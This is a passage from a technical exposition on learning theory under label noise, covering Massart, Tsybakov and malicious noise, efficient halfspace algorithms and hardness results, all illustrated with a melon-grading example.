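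In the previous section, a rival with a true error of 5% differed from the target on about 210 of 4,200 melons. With η = 30%, random flips make about 63 of those labels wrong, so the target matches 147 of them and the rival matches 63. If the adversary leaves 20 of those 63 labels correct, the target matches 167 and the rival matches 43.

Because of the coupling, both sample bounds for random flips also hold for Massart noise, with η as the upper bound. But to beat the labeler, the student must now get its error below OPT, which may be far smaller than η. For the class of 2²⁰ lists, with η = 40% and δ = 5%, the sharper bound guarantees a better student after about 2,100 labels if the labeler errs on 40% of all melons. If the labeler instead has a 40% flip rate on a tenth of the melons and never errs on the rest, the student must get its error below 4%, which takes about 21,000 labels by the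 same bound. The tenfold increase makes sense because only a tenth of the labels come from melons on which the student can improve on the labeler.

The argument works for any way of choosing which flips to decline, as long as the coin determines where the opportunities to flip arise. Sloan's thesis also claims the result for an adversary who sees the whole batch and mislabels any fraction η of it, but that claim is false. It relies on the assumption that moving a false label from one melon to another can't hurt the target. Moving one from a melon on which the target and the rival agree to one on which they differ shrinks the target's lead by two. The strict grader's labels are a counterexample, since all the false ones lie between 60 and 70 and ERM picks 70. Diochnos constructs another.

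### How fast the error falls

Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, worked out how the accuracy of ERM improves with the number of labels, n. For a class of VC dimension d that contains the target, they proved that the expected excess disagreement is at most a constant times

d/(n(1 − 2η)) · (1 + log(n(1 − 2η)²/d)),

provided that 1 − 2η is larger than √(d/n). To bound the true error, we divide by 1 − 2η once more. Apart from the logarithm, this gives d/(n(1 − 2η)²), the same rate as for random flips.

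Without any bound on the flip probabilities, the best general guarantee for the excess disagreement is of order √(d/n). With d = 10, n = 100,000 and η = 40%, and ignoring constants, the general rate gives 1% and the fast rate gives 0.05%, or about 0.35% with the logarithmic factor. The fast rate's relative advantage grows with the sample, since cutting the excess disagreement to a tenth takes about ten times as many labels at the fast rate and a hundred times as many at the general one.

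The fast rate is possible because only the examples on which the target and its rival differ add sampling error to the comparison, as with the sharper bound for random flips. If the rival has true error e, the standard deviation of the measured gap is therefore at most about √(e/n), while the gap itself is at least (1 − 2η)e. With e = 1% and the numbers above, the gap is at least 0.2 percentage points and the standard deviation is at most about 0.03 points, so the student can tell the two apart. In general, the gap exceeds the standard deviation once e is above 1/(n(1 − 2η)²), which is the fast rate for a single rival.

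This reasoning fails if η(x) can be arbitrarily close to 1/2. A rival can then differ from the target on half of all inputs with hardly any excess disagreement, because the labels of those inputs are close to coin tosses. The sampling error is then of order 1/√n, however small the gap is. Massart and Nédélec point out that earlier lower bounds use distributions of this kind as their worst cases.

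The worst flip rate therefore affects the speed of learning more than the average flip rate does. An earlier bound by Luc Devroye and Gábor Lugosi was of order √(OPT · d/n), up to a logarithmic factor, which is close to the fast rate only when wrong labels are very rare. Massart and Nédélec's bound gives the fast rate even when a quarter of all labels are wrong, as long as the errors are spread evenly across inputs.

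They also proved that no method can improve on ERM by more than a constant times the logarithmic factor. The logarithm can be dropped for some classes, but it is unavoidable for halfspaces in two or more dimensions at any fixed noise rate above zero.

### Labels that are nearly coin tosses

As η approaches 1/2, the fast rate gets worse until it equals the general rate at 1 − 2η = √(d/n). In the example with d = 10 and 100,000 labels, they meet at η = 49.5%. Beyond that point, the excess disagreement is still at most of order 1%, but this no longer limits the true error. If every label has a 49.5% chance of being flipped, a hypothesis that is wrong about every melon disagrees with 50.5% of the labels, only one percentage point more than the target does.

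Hanneke and colleagues consider even a uniform bound below 1/2 on the flip probability too rigid, since a few images may be so blurry that their labels are little better than guesses. Tsybakov noise, which Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov introduced in 1999, allows such inputs if they are rare. For every t, the share of inputs with a flip probability within t of 1/2 is at most a constant times t^(α/(1 − α)), where α is between 0 and 1. A smaller α allows more of these inputs.

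For example, suppose a grader guesses at random when a melon reads 60, and the flip probability falls by two percentage points for each point of sugar above or below 60, reaching zero at 35 and 85. The share of melons whose flip probability is within t of 1/2 is then t, so α = 1/2. A threshold with true error e has an excess disagreement of 2e², which is 2% for the threshold of 70 and 0.02% for the threshold of 61. The target still has the fewest disagreements, but the thresholds closest to it are much harder to rule out than under Massart noise.

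The best possible rate for the excess disagreement under Tsybakov noise is (d/n)^(1/(2 − α)). Hanneke and colleagues proved this in 2026 with an algorithm that divides the inputs into regions of roughly similar noise. Massart and Nédélec's analysis of ERM had left a logarithmic gap between the upper and lower bounds for twenty years. The rate approaches 1/n as α goes to 1, and 1/√n as α goes to 0. For the grader who guesses at 60, it is n^(−2/3), so the guaranteed true error falls as n^(−1/3). The student can still get arbitrarily close to the target, but it needs about a thousand times as many labels to reduce the guaranteed error to a tenth of its value.

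### Learning from several sources at once

Suppose that k packing houses use the same mark for ripeness but handle different mixes of melons, and a student wants an accurate rule for each house. With correct labels, it needs on the order of (d + k)/ε labels in total, so each additional house costs little. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, asked whether this remains true under Massart noise, and found that it doesn't. Even if every label has the same flip probability of 25%, the student needs at least on the order of

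d/ε + k · min(1/ε², d/ε)

labels, where ε is the permitted excess disagreement at each house. With d = 50, k = 20 and ε = 1%, and again without constants, this is 105,000 labels, compared with 7,000 when all labels are correct. Learning the rule separately for every house takes about 100,000, so pooling the data saves nothing.

The student needs the extra labels to check its rule at each house. By training on pooled data, it can find a rule that works well at half of the houses or more, but it doesn't know which ones. With correct labels, about 1/ε labels from a house are enough to detect a bad rule. With noisy labels, the student has to distinguish a disagreement rate of 25% from one of 26%, which takes on the order of 1/ε², or 10,000, labels per house. It could instead learn the target at that house from the house's own labels, at the fast rate. The student therefore keeps the fast rate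 only if it gives up the reduction in labels that comes from sharing data.

Hanashiro and colleagues also found a statistical difference between random flips and Massart noise that doesn't exist with a single source. If the flips are random and the student knows their rate, it knows how often the target disagrees with the labels from each source. Under Massart noise, this rate of disagreement may differ between sources, and a student that has to match it at every source without knowing it needs on the order of k√d/ε additional labels. This can exceed the number needed for checking only for very rich classes, those with d above 1/ε².

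## Why do efficient algorithms stall at the Massart noise bound?

The sample bounds for Massart noise assume the student can run ERM, which may take too long for any computer. Most research on whether a faster algorithm can do as well concerns halfspaces, which are rules such as "ripe if a weighted sum of sugar, weight and firmness exceeds a threshold", where the student doesn't know the weights or the threshold.

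When the labels are correct, linear programming finds weights that fit them in polynomial time. With random flips, the algorithm by Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala still gets arbitrarily close to the target. With agnostic noise, Amit Daniely gave evidence in 2016 that no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than a coin toss on every distribution of inputs, even when OPT is close to zero. Massart noise lies between random flips and agnostic noise.

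### A question from 1988

In 1988, Sloan asked whether an efficient algorithm exists for learning disjunctions under Massart noise. Disjunctions are very simple halfspaces, with rules of the form "ripe if the melon passes at least one check on the list". Edith Cohen asked the same about halfspaces in general in 1997. In a 2003 tutorial, Avrim Blum highlighted a case that sounds easy, asking whether an efficient algorithm can learn a disjunction with 49% error when Massart noise flips each label with probability at most 1%. The question remained open until 2019, when Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos gave an efficient algorithm for all halfspaces in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*.

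The methods for random flips fail because they rely on knowing the flip rate. In the shipping example, Kearns's correction for η = 30% recovered the true answer of 40% from a noisy answer of 37%. If the labeler still mislabels 30% of the ripe melons but none of the unripe ones, the noisy answer drops to 34%, and the same correction turns it into 32.5%. The student's estimate gets worse even though the labeler makes fewer mistakes. *Classification Under Misspecification* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) remarks that algorithms for random flips are almost always tuned too closely to one fixed noise rate.

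### How the 2019 algorithm works

We can assume that the threshold is zero, because a threshold is equivalent to a weight on an extra feature that is the same for every melon. Call a melon's weighted sum its score. A positive score means "ripe" and a negative one means "unripe". If the weight vector has length 1, the size of the score is the melon's distance from the boundary between the two answers, which we can use as a measure of confidence.

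1. **Minimize a substitute for the disagreement rate.** Counting disagreements gives a function with many local minima. The algorithm instead charges (1 − λ) times the size of the score when the prediction disagrees with the label, and gives back λ times the size of the score when they agree. It sets λ slightly above η. This loss is convex, so gradient descent can find its minimum.
2. **Keep only the confident predictions.** The algorithm looks for a cutoff such that the melons with scores at least that large have the lowest disagreement rate, provided that they make up more than a tiny share of the total. It fixes the predictions for these melons.
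3. **Start again on the rest.** The algorithm finds new weights and a new cutoff for the remaining melons, and repeats this until fewer than a fraction ε are left.
4. **Output the list.** To classify a new melon, the student goes through the list of halfspaces and uses the first one whose score for that melon reaches its cutoff.

The first two steps work because the expected loss on a single input is

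(probability of disagreeing with the label − λ) × size of the score.

The target disagrees with the label of x with probability η(x), which is below λ, so its expected loss is negative at every x. The minimum expected loss is therefore negative too. The minimizing weights may not have a low disagreement rate overall, but they must have a low rate among the melons with scores above some cutoff.

For example, let λ be 30%, and suppose the weights give 40% of melons a score of size 0.5 and the other 60% a score of size 0.1. The predictions disagree with 10% of the labels in the first group and 45% in the second. The expected loss is 0.4 × 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.15 = −0.031. The predictions disagree with 31% of the labels overall, but the algorithm can keep the confident group, where the rate is 10%, and find new weights for the rest. In general, the loss is an average over all cutoffs,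 so if it is negative, the melons above at least one cutoff must have a disagreement rate below λ.

The algorithm can start again on the remaining melons because the Massart bound holds for every subset of inputs, but this is also why it only reaches an error of η. The average flip rate may be far lower among all melons than among those left after a few rounds. The analysis has to allow for the worst case in every round, where every remaining melon has a flip rate of η.

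Diakonikolas and colleagues first prove the result for halfspaces with a margin γ, where all inputs have length at most 1 and none lies within distance γ of the target's boundary. With this margin, the algorithm needs about 1/(γε) rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Without a margin, the algorithm removes outliers before each round and rescales the remaining inputs so that enough of them lie away from any possible boundary.

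Minimizing a convex loss once is not enough under Massart noise. For every decreasing convex loss, there are two-dimensional inputs on which the weights that minimize it have an error rate of at least η/(8γ), or 50% if that is smaller. With η = 10%, this is 25% for a margin γ of 0.05 and 50% for a margin of 0.025. A convex loss gives more weight to inputs far from the boundary, so a few wrong labels there can outweigh many correct ones close to it. With random flips and a margin, a single minimization is enough, because the student knows the average effect of the flips in advance and can choose a loss that cancels it.

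Chen and colleagues observed a related failure on real data with demographic groups. When they added more label noise outside one group, some standard algorithms made much worse predictions for that group, even though its labels were no noisier than before. Their algorithm, which tolerates varying noise rates, avoided this.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm also outputs a single halfspace instead of a list. They describe learning as a game in which the student picks the halfspace's weights and an opponent then reweights the melons to make the student's loss as large as possible. The target's loss stays negative under any reweighting. Against an opponent with complete freedom, only weights with the lowest possible disagreement rate could keep the loss negative. But such an opponent could count only melons so rare that the student never sees one, so nobody can compute its best move. Chen and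 colleagues therefore restrict the opponent to moves that an algorithm can find, and the guarantee is again η + ε.

The efficient algorithms initially needed very large samples. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) compares some of the sample sizes, given here without constants and logarithms. With correct labels, about 1/(γ²ε) examples are enough, which is 10,000 for γ = 0.1 and ε = 1%. Massart noise with η well below 1/2 hardly changes this number if running time doesn't matter. The bound for the efficient algorithm of 2019 was 1/(γ³ε⁵), or 10 trillion, and the 2020 algorithm uses about 1/(γ⁴ε³), or 10 billion.

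### The same guarantee can mean a good student or a bad one

The η + ε guarantee bounds how often the classifier disagrees with the noisy labels. The bound this implies on its disagreement with the true labels depends on how the label errors are spread across examples.

Suppose the labeler flips each label with probability 30% on 5% of inputs and never errs on the rest. Then η is 30%, but OPT is only 1.5%. A hypothesis that disagrees with 30% of the labels meets the guarantee, and its true error can be as high as 31.5%. This happens if it is wrong on all the noisy inputs, which contributes 3.5 percentage points of disagreement, and on another 26.5% of inputs, where the labels are always correct. If it is right on all the noisy inputs instead, its true error is still 28.5%. In either case, this student errs about twenty times as often as the labeler.

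If the labeler flips each label with probability 30%, a disagreement rate of 30% means the student has found the target. The table shows some cases in between, ignoring ε.

| Share of inputs with a 30% flip rate | Labeler's error (OPT) | Highest true error compatible with 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 31.5% |
| 25% | 7.5% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 15% | 37.5% |
| 75% | 22.5% | 18.75% |
| 100% | 30% | 0% |

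For a labeler of this kind, more than about 71% of inputs must be noisy before the guarantee ensures that the student is more accurate than the labeler. The guarantee becomes less useful as the labeler's average accuracy rises.

Diakonikolas and colleagues note that the algorithm does very slightly better than η when OPT is lower. With a margin of 0.1, they calculate that the bound in the 5% example falls by only about 0.005 percentage points. They also show that using a different convex loss in the first step would not bring the guarantee below a constant fraction of η, and suggest that improving on η may be computationally hard.

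### Evidence that no efficient algorithm does better

A student with access to a better teacher could get below η. Chen and colleagues show how to convert any hypothesis, however complicated, into a single halfspace whose disagreement rate is at most ε higher. The conversion needs only the teacher's answers and some noisy labels, so a teacher close to OPT produces a student close to OPT. They also prove that, without a teacher, no efficient statistical query algorithm achieves OPT + ε for every small ε. Their hard cases have an OPT close to 1/2, so the proof does not rule out an efficient algorithm that guarantees, say, twice OPT.

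Diakonikolas and Kane ruled this out for statistical queries. Their theorem applies to any constants c and c′ with 0 < c < 1 and 0 < c′ < 1 − c, any sufficiently large number of features m, and any η between 0 and 1/2. No algorithm that makes at most exp((log m)^(1+c)) queries, each with a tolerance of at least exp(−(log m)^(1+c)), can guarantee a disagreement rate below Ω(η), some fixed fraction of η. This limit on queries grows faster than any polynomial in m. The theorem holds even if OPT is as low as exp(−(log m)^c′), which tends to zero as m grows.

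Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, raised the lower bound on error from a fixed fraction of η to η itself. They proved that no statistical query algorithm with polynomially many queries and a tolerance of at least one over a polynomial can guarantee error below η. This holds with OPT as low as 2^(−(log m)^c) for any constant c below 1, and even if every flip probability is either 0 or η, as in the 5% example. The 2019 algorithm can run on statistical queries, so η is the best error that efficient statistical query algorithms can guarantee.

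The OPT in these results is close to the level at which the problem becomes easy. If OPT is about (log m)/m, a batch of m labels has a chance of roughly 1/m of containing no mistakes. A student can draw many batches, fit a halfspace to each as though all its labels were correct, and keep the one that agrees best with fresh labels. To get a sense of the sizes, take m = 2²⁰, about a million features, with c = 0.9 and logarithms to base 2. The hard case then has about one wrong label in 29,000, and the easy one has about one in 52,000. (The theorems only apply for large enough m, so these numbers are only illustrative.)

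Statistical query bounds don't cover every algorithm, as elimination for parities shows. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) therefore proves a bound for all polynomial-time algorithms, assuming that a problem from cryptography called Learning with Errors (LWE) is hard. LWE resembles learning parities from noisy labels. We receive many linear equations in n unknown integers, modulo q, each with a small error on the right-hand side. The task is to distinguish these equations from ones with random right-hand sides. Many cryptographers believe that this takes close to exponential time.

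If no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^(n^a) for any fixed a below 1, then no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a disagreement rate below Ω(η) for halfspaces with Massart noise. This holds when η is a small positive constant and OPT is at most 2^(−(log N)^(1−ζ)), where N is the number of features and ζ is any positive constant. The bound applies to any hypothesis the student can evaluate quickly, not only to halfspaces. It leaves open whether an efficient algorithm outside the statistical query model could improve on η by a constant factor, which Nasser and Tiegel's result rules out within that model.

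The proof selects and transforms Learning with Errors (LWE) equations to produce labeled examples. If the equations' right-hand sides are random, the labels are almost independent of the features, and no student can predict them well. If the equations have a solution, the labels follow a halfspace with a little Massart noise. A student that learned such halfspaces well would have a low disagreement rate only in the second case, so running it would solve LWE.

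These bounds also limit how well the student can do compared with its labeler. True error is at least the disagreement rate minus OPT, so a student stuck at a disagreement rate of η has a true error of at least η − OPT. That exceeds the labeler's error, OPT, whenever OPT is below η/2. The cryptographic result leads to the same conclusion, because in it OPT tends to zero while the disagreement rate stays above a fixed fraction of η. Under the LWE assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee that the student even matches the labeler on every distribution of inputs, although ERM could find the target almost exactly with enough labels.

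Researchers still regard η + ε as the best efficient guarantee. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes it that way and extends it to a target that changes over time. If the distribution of labeled examples shifts by at most Δ from one example to the next, the paper's algorithm achieves an error of η plus a term of order Δ^(1/3)/γ. A student with unlimited time could reach OPT plus a term of order √Δ/γ. Ignoring constants and the margin γ, a drift of one in a million adds 1 percentage point to the efficient student's error and 0.1 points to the unlimited student's. Ma and colleagues give evidence that efficient algorithms can't avoid the slower rate even under random flips.

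### What the hard cases look like

Statistical query algorithms have trouble with halfspaces for a reason similar to why they fail on parities. In both cases, the labels depend on something the algorithms can't detect from simple statistics.

The construction starts with a few measurements and a rule that compares a polynomial in them with a threshold. This rule is a halfspace if the student treats every product of measurements as a feature. For example, three measurements a, b and c have ten products of degree at most two, counting the constant 1, and the rule "ripe if a² + bc exceeds 2" compares a weighted sum of those ten with a threshold. In the hard cases, there are many more products than measurements.

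A fraction η of the melons are labeled "unripe", so a student that always answers "ripe" disagrees with a fraction η of the labels. To do better, it has to find a hidden direction in the space of measurements. Almost all the unripe melons lie in certain stripes along this direction, and a polynomial can mark out the stripes. In every other direction, the measurements follow the same Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) for both labels. Nasser and Tiegel choose each label's distribution along the hidden direction so that its average, variance and many higher moments almost match those of that Gaussian. A statistical query about any other direction therefore gives nearly the same answer for both labels. When each melon has many measurements, there are too many directions to try them all.

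If all labels were correct, linear programming could find the stripes using the products as features. In the hard cases, a few wrong "unripe" labels outside the stripes make the moments match. They are such a small share of all the labels that OPT can be close to zero.

### Which inputs make the problem easier

Products of measurements are unusual data because a determines a². If the inputs are spread more evenly, efficient algorithms can get arbitrarily close to the target.

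An early result of this kind, from 2015, covered inputs spread evenly over a sphere but required η to be below about one in a million. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) gave a simple algorithm for any η below 1/2 and a broad family of distributions. The family includes every log-concave distribution (one whose density has a concave logarithm) with mean zero and the same variance in all directions, such as the Gaussian. The result assumes that the target's boundary passes through the origin.

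Their algorithm minimizes a smoothed count of disagreements. Each wrong prediction adds close to 1 to this count and each right one close to 0, with a steep curve joining the two near the boundary. A wrong label far from the boundary therefore adds only about 1, however far away it is. This loss isn't convex, but they prove that for these distributions, the weights are close to the target's wherever the slope of the loss is close to zero, so gradient descent won't stop at a bad solution. The proof uses the fact that, in every two-dimensional projection, the inputs neither pile up in one place nor leave a gap around the origin.

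With log-concave inputs and d features, about d/ε⁴ labels are enough to reach a true error of ε, up to logarithms and a factor polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η). If the labeler in the 5% example labeled such inputs, the student could beat it by getting a true error below 1.5% in polynomial time.

Moving the boundary away from the origin makes the problem harder. The extra constant feature that handled the threshold earlier doesn't help here, because a constant is not Gaussian and adding one breaks the assumption about the inputs. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm whose running time depends on p, the share of inputs with the rarer correct label. A boundary through the origin has p = 1/2. For η a fixed distance below 1/2, the algorithm gets within ε of OPT in time d^O(log(1/p)), times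 a polynomial in 1/ε. This is polynomial in d if p is a fixed constant. If p may be as small as ε, it becomes d^O(log(1/ε)), which is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows with a logarithm. If the exponent were exactly log₂(1/p), then with 100 features, going from p = 1/4 to p = 1/64 would multiply the time by a hundred million. The paper also proves a matching lower bound for statistical query algorithms, so the slowdown when one label is rare seems to be inherent.

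The same work allows η = 1/2, so some labels can be completely random. It cites evidence that human annotators, especially non-experts, often guess on hard examples. At this noise level, statistical query algorithms need quasi-polynomial time to get within ε of OPT, even if the boundary passes through the origin.

### Checking whether the assumptions hold

A student usually can't be sure that its inputs are Gaussian or that its labels have Massart noise. If either assumption is wrong, the guarantees above no longer apply. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, gave the first efficient way to check both. Their algorithm either rejects the data or accepts them and returns a hypothesis, and it has to meet two conditions:

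- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the disagreement rate of the hypothesis is, with high probability, at most ε above that of the best halfspace, whatever the data look like.
- **Completeness:** if the data do satisfy the assumptions, it accepts with high probability.

Completeness prevents the algorithm from rejecting everything. The algorithm runs in polynomial time when inputs are Gaussian, boundaries pass through the origin, and η is a fixed distance below 1/2.

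The algorithm first runs any existing learner for Massart noise to get a hypothesis, then has to certify that no other halfspace does much better. Checking the others one by one would take time exponential in the number of features, so it cuts the inputs into thin strips parallel to the hypothesis's boundary and compares simple averages within each strip to the values they would have if the inputs were Gaussian. If these match, the angle between the hypothesis's boundary and any other halfspace's boundary roughly predicts the share of inputs on which the two differ. A second test bounds how much accuracy the other halfspace could gain on those inputs.

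Goel and colleagues suggest using this to choose between algorithms. The certified method for agnostic noise takes time of order d^(1/ε²), up to logarithms in the exponent, so it makes sense to run the fast tester first and the slow method only if the tester rejects.

At η = 1/2, testing becomes much harder than learning. If every label is a coin toss, all hypotheses disagree with half of the labels, so a learner can output any of them. But a tester must accept these data and certify that no halfspace does better. Cryptographic assumptions imply that no efficient algorithm can distinguish these data from certain other data sets that some halfspace does fit better.

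Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*, extended the test to boundaries that don't pass through the origin. It takes quasi-polynomial time, as learning without a test does. The exponent also grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², up to logarithms. This factor is 6.25 at η = 30% and 100 at η = 45%, and they show that statistical query algorithms can't avoid this growth. Without a test, the time needed to learn a halfspace through the origin grows only polynomially in 1/(1 − 2η).

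Even a successful test certifies only that the student's rule agrees with the labels. If a strict grader labels Gaussian inputs with a halfspace of its own, the tester has to accept the data, because the labels satisfy the Massart condition with the grader's halfspace as the target. The student then returns a rule very close to the grader's, with a valid certificate and about the same true error as the grader.

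## Why can no student get below a set error under malicious noise?

Random flips and Massart noise corrupt only the labels. Under malicious noise, an adversary can also invent inputs, and no student can then get below a certain error rate, no matter how many examples it has or how long it computes.

Valiant introduced this model in 1985, a year after PAC learning. The adversary writes each example with probability η. It has unlimited computing power and knows the target, the distribution and the current state of the student's algorithm. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), justify this pessimistic model on the grounds that PAC learning assumes nothing about how the inputs are distributed, so it would be odd to assume that the errors are well behaved. They give the example of hardware faults, which may be rare but can corrupt data unpredictably. Valiant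 suspected that learning in this model would be feasible only at very low noise rates, and Kearns and Li later proved it.

### Two targets that produce the same data

According to their theorem, a student can guarantee a true error below ε only if the noise rate is below ε/(1 + ε). They prove it with their "method of induced distributions", which finds two possible targets, and an adversary for each, such that the student receives the same data in both cases. In the original proof, the student can request positive and negative examples separately. Diochnos gives a simpler version that uses a single source of examples and also works for melons.

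Suppose that 75% of melons read 80 and 25% read 65. The cutoff for ripeness is either 60 or 70, and the student has to find out which. A melon that reads 80 is ripe in both cases, so only the melons that read 65 are in doubt. The noise rate is 20%, and whenever the adversary chooses the example, it shows a melon that reads 65 with the wrong label.

| Example | Share of the data | With η = 20% and ε = 25% |
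|---|---|---|
| Reads 80, labeled "ripe" | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | 60% |
| Reads 65, correct label | (1 − η)ε | 20% |
| Reads 65, wrong label | η | 20% |

These shares are the induced distribution, which the student's examples come from. If the mark is 60, the honest melons at 65 are labeled "ripe" and the forged ones "unripe"; if it is 70, the labels are swapped. In both cases, melons at 65 labeled "ripe" make up 20% of the student's examples and those labeled "unripe" another 20%, so the data don't favor either mark. A deterministic hypothesis must give all melons at 65 the same label, and if that label is wrong, it errs on 25% of all melons. Whatever method the student uses, it picks the wrong label at least half the time for one of the two marks.

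For a general ε, the adversary needs the honest and the forged examples at the disputed input to be equally common. This means (1 − η)ε = η, or η = ε/(1 + ε). Solving for ε gives η/(1 − η), the lowest error a deterministic student can guarantee at noise rate η. If the adversary gets more turns than it needs, it can show honest examples on some of them. The argument works for any class with two rules that agree on one input and differ on another, which includes nearly every class of interest.

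The adversary in the proof uses few of its powers. It has to know the target, but it computes nothing, ignores what the student does and keeps sending the same example.

Knowing the distribution doesn't help the student either. If 25% of melons read 65 but 40% of the student's examples do, the student can infer that all the forgeries are at 65, but not which of the two labels they carry.

A larger sample has the same proportions. Among 1,000 examples, there are about 200 genuine melons at 65 and 200 forged ones, and among a million, there are about 200,000 of each. If the adversary could change only labels, it could mislabel about 50 of the 250 melons at 65 in a batch of 1,000, and the 200 correct labels would far outnumber the wrong ones.

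To guarantee an error below 10%, a deterministic student needs a malicious noise rate below 9.1%, and to guarantee one below 1%, it needs a rate below 0.99%. With random flips, a student can still reach any target error above zero at a noise rate of 49%.

### ERM reaches the limit

No deterministic student can improve on ERM's guarantee by more than sampling error. In a batch of 1,000 examples with 200 forgeries, the target disagrees with at most the 200 forged labels. ERM picks the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements, so its choice also disagrees with at most 200 labels. In the worst case, all 200 disagreements are on the 800 honest examples, an error rate of 200/800 = 25%. In general, if a fraction η of the batch is forged, this bound is η/(1 − η). The honest examples are a fair sample from the distribution, so in a large enough batch the true error is close to the error rate on them.

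The limit of η/(1 − η) is always above η, the share of the data that the adversary supplies, so no deterministic student can guarantee a true error below that share for every distribution. At η = 1/3, the limit is 50%, which the student could match by labelling each melon by coin toss.

As with other kinds of noise, ERM may take too long to run. Kearns and Li give an efficient algorithm that tolerates the highest possible noise rate for symmetric functions, which depend only on how many checks a melon passes. For lists of checks, they show that finding an efficient algorithm that tolerates close to the highest possible rate and outputs such a list is at least as hard as improving on the best approximation then known for the set cover problem. In that problem, the goal is to find the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every element.

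ERM also needs examples with both labels. Suppose the student again has 20 yes-or-no checks but sees only melons labeled "ripe", and the target list contains only check 7. Among the ripe melons, 95% pass every check, and the other 5% fail exactly one check other than number 7. These fall into 19 kinds, each making up 0.26% of ripe melons. Every unripe melon fails only check 7. With a noise rate of 0.26%, the adversary can show the student unripe melons labeled "ripe" as often as each of the other 19 kinds appears. The student then sees 20 equally common kinds of imperfect melon and cannot tell which one is unripe.

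Kearns and Li conclude that a student that sees only positive examples can't guarantee an error below ε on both ripe and unripe melons once the noise rate reaches ε/(n − 1), where n is the number of checks. (This assumes that the student must succeed with probability above 1 − 1/n, because otherwise a lucky guess could be enough.) With both kinds of label, the limit for ε = 5% is 4.8%, about 18 times as high. The adversary in this example only labels genuine unripe melons as ripe. Random mislabeling has the same effect, so the ε/(n − 1) limit also applies under random noise when the student sees only positive examples.

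### What changes if the student can toss a coin

A randomized hypothesis that flips a fair coin at 65 has a true error of 12.5% whether the mark is 60 or 70. Kearns and Li wrote that their results also hold for randomized hypotheses, but this hypothesis is a counterexample for this theorem.

In this example, the student can't guarantee a lower error than it would get by flipping a fair coin. If it answers "ripe" at 65 with probability q, its error is 25% × (1 − q) when the mark is 60 and 25% × q when the mark is 70. These errors add up to 25%, so at least one of them is 12.5% or more. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues proved in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999) that, in general, no student can guarantee an error below half of η/(1 − η).

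They came close to this limit only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs, so that a student could more or less memorize the labels of each input. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, they got the error down to 6/7 of the deterministic limit. Their method requires solving a hard combinatorial problem and doesn't seem to become efficient even if ERM is fast. They asked whether a student could get down to half the deterministic limit with a reasonable sample, and Blanc proved in 2026 that it can.

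| Noise rate η | Best deterministic guarantee | Guarantee from 1999 with a reasonable sample | Best randomized guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 0.87% | 0.51% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 9.5% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 25% | 21.4% | 12.5% |
| 33.3% | 50% | 42.9% | 25% |

(All the guarantees leave out sampling error.)

With the 1999 method, a student gets its error below the noise rate η only if η is less than 1/7. At the new limit, it does so for every η below 1/2. So a student's error rate can be lower than the fraction of corrupt examples, even when the adversary chooses both the input and the label, but the error doesn't go to zero as the sample grows.

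The deterministic limit depends on heavy points. Suppose instead that all readings are equally common and the mark is either 60 or 85. The adversary can still make the two cases look identical by spreading its forgeries evenly between 60 and 85. But the student can now avoid flipping a coin by choosing a threshold of 72.5, which misclassifies 12.5% of melons in either case. Blanc shows that if there are no heavy points, the student can turn any randomized hypothesis into a deterministic one with about the same error. The student randomly chooses an answer for each input in advance, then always gives that answer.

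### How to get down to half the error

At 65, the student could tell that it should toss a coin because both labels were equally common. If most inputs appear only once in the batch, it's harder to tell where the student should randomize its predictions and by how much. Blanc's solution starts with a condition on the hypothesis, which the student can check without knowing which examples are corrupted.

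Write +1 for "ripe" and −1 for "unripe". For an example with input x and label y, let c(x) be the answer of some rule c in the class, and let g(x), between −1 and 1, represent the student's randomized hypothesis. Blanc defines the loss on this example as

c(x)y · (2 − g(x)y) − g(x)y.

If c agrees with the label, this equals 2 − 2g(x)y, which is four times the probability that the student's answer differs from the label. If c disagrees with the label, the loss is −2 whatever the student answers. The student looks for a hypothesis whose average loss is at most zero for every rule c in the class. This means that

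expected errors on the examples that c fits ≤ ½ × number of examples that c doesn't fit.

One of these rules is the target, which fits every honest example, so any example it doesn't fit is a forgery. With 200 forgeries among 1,000 examples, the student makes at most 100 expected errors on the 800 honest ones, or 12.5%. The same inequality holds for ERM without the factor of ½, so its limit is twice as high.

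We can check the condition for the coin at 65. A threshold of 60 fits 800 of the 1,000 examples, including 200 melons at 65, and the coin gets about 100 of those 200 wrong. That is about half the number of examples that the threshold doesn't fit, which is also 200. The numbers are the same for a threshold of 70.

To show that a suitable hypothesis exists for every batch, Blanc considers a game in which the student chooses a hypothesis and an opponent chooses a rule c to maximize the loss. The loss is linear in g(x), so if the student mixes several hypotheses, its loss is the average of theirs. Blanc can therefore apply von Neumann's minimax theorem. If, for each probability distribution over rules that the opponent might announce in advance, the student has a hypothesis with low loss, then it also has one mix of hypotheses with low loss against every rule.

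A student can respond much more easily to a lottery it already knows. Suppose a rule drawn from the lottery labels a particular melon ripe with probability 60%, and let q be the probability that the student labels it ripe.

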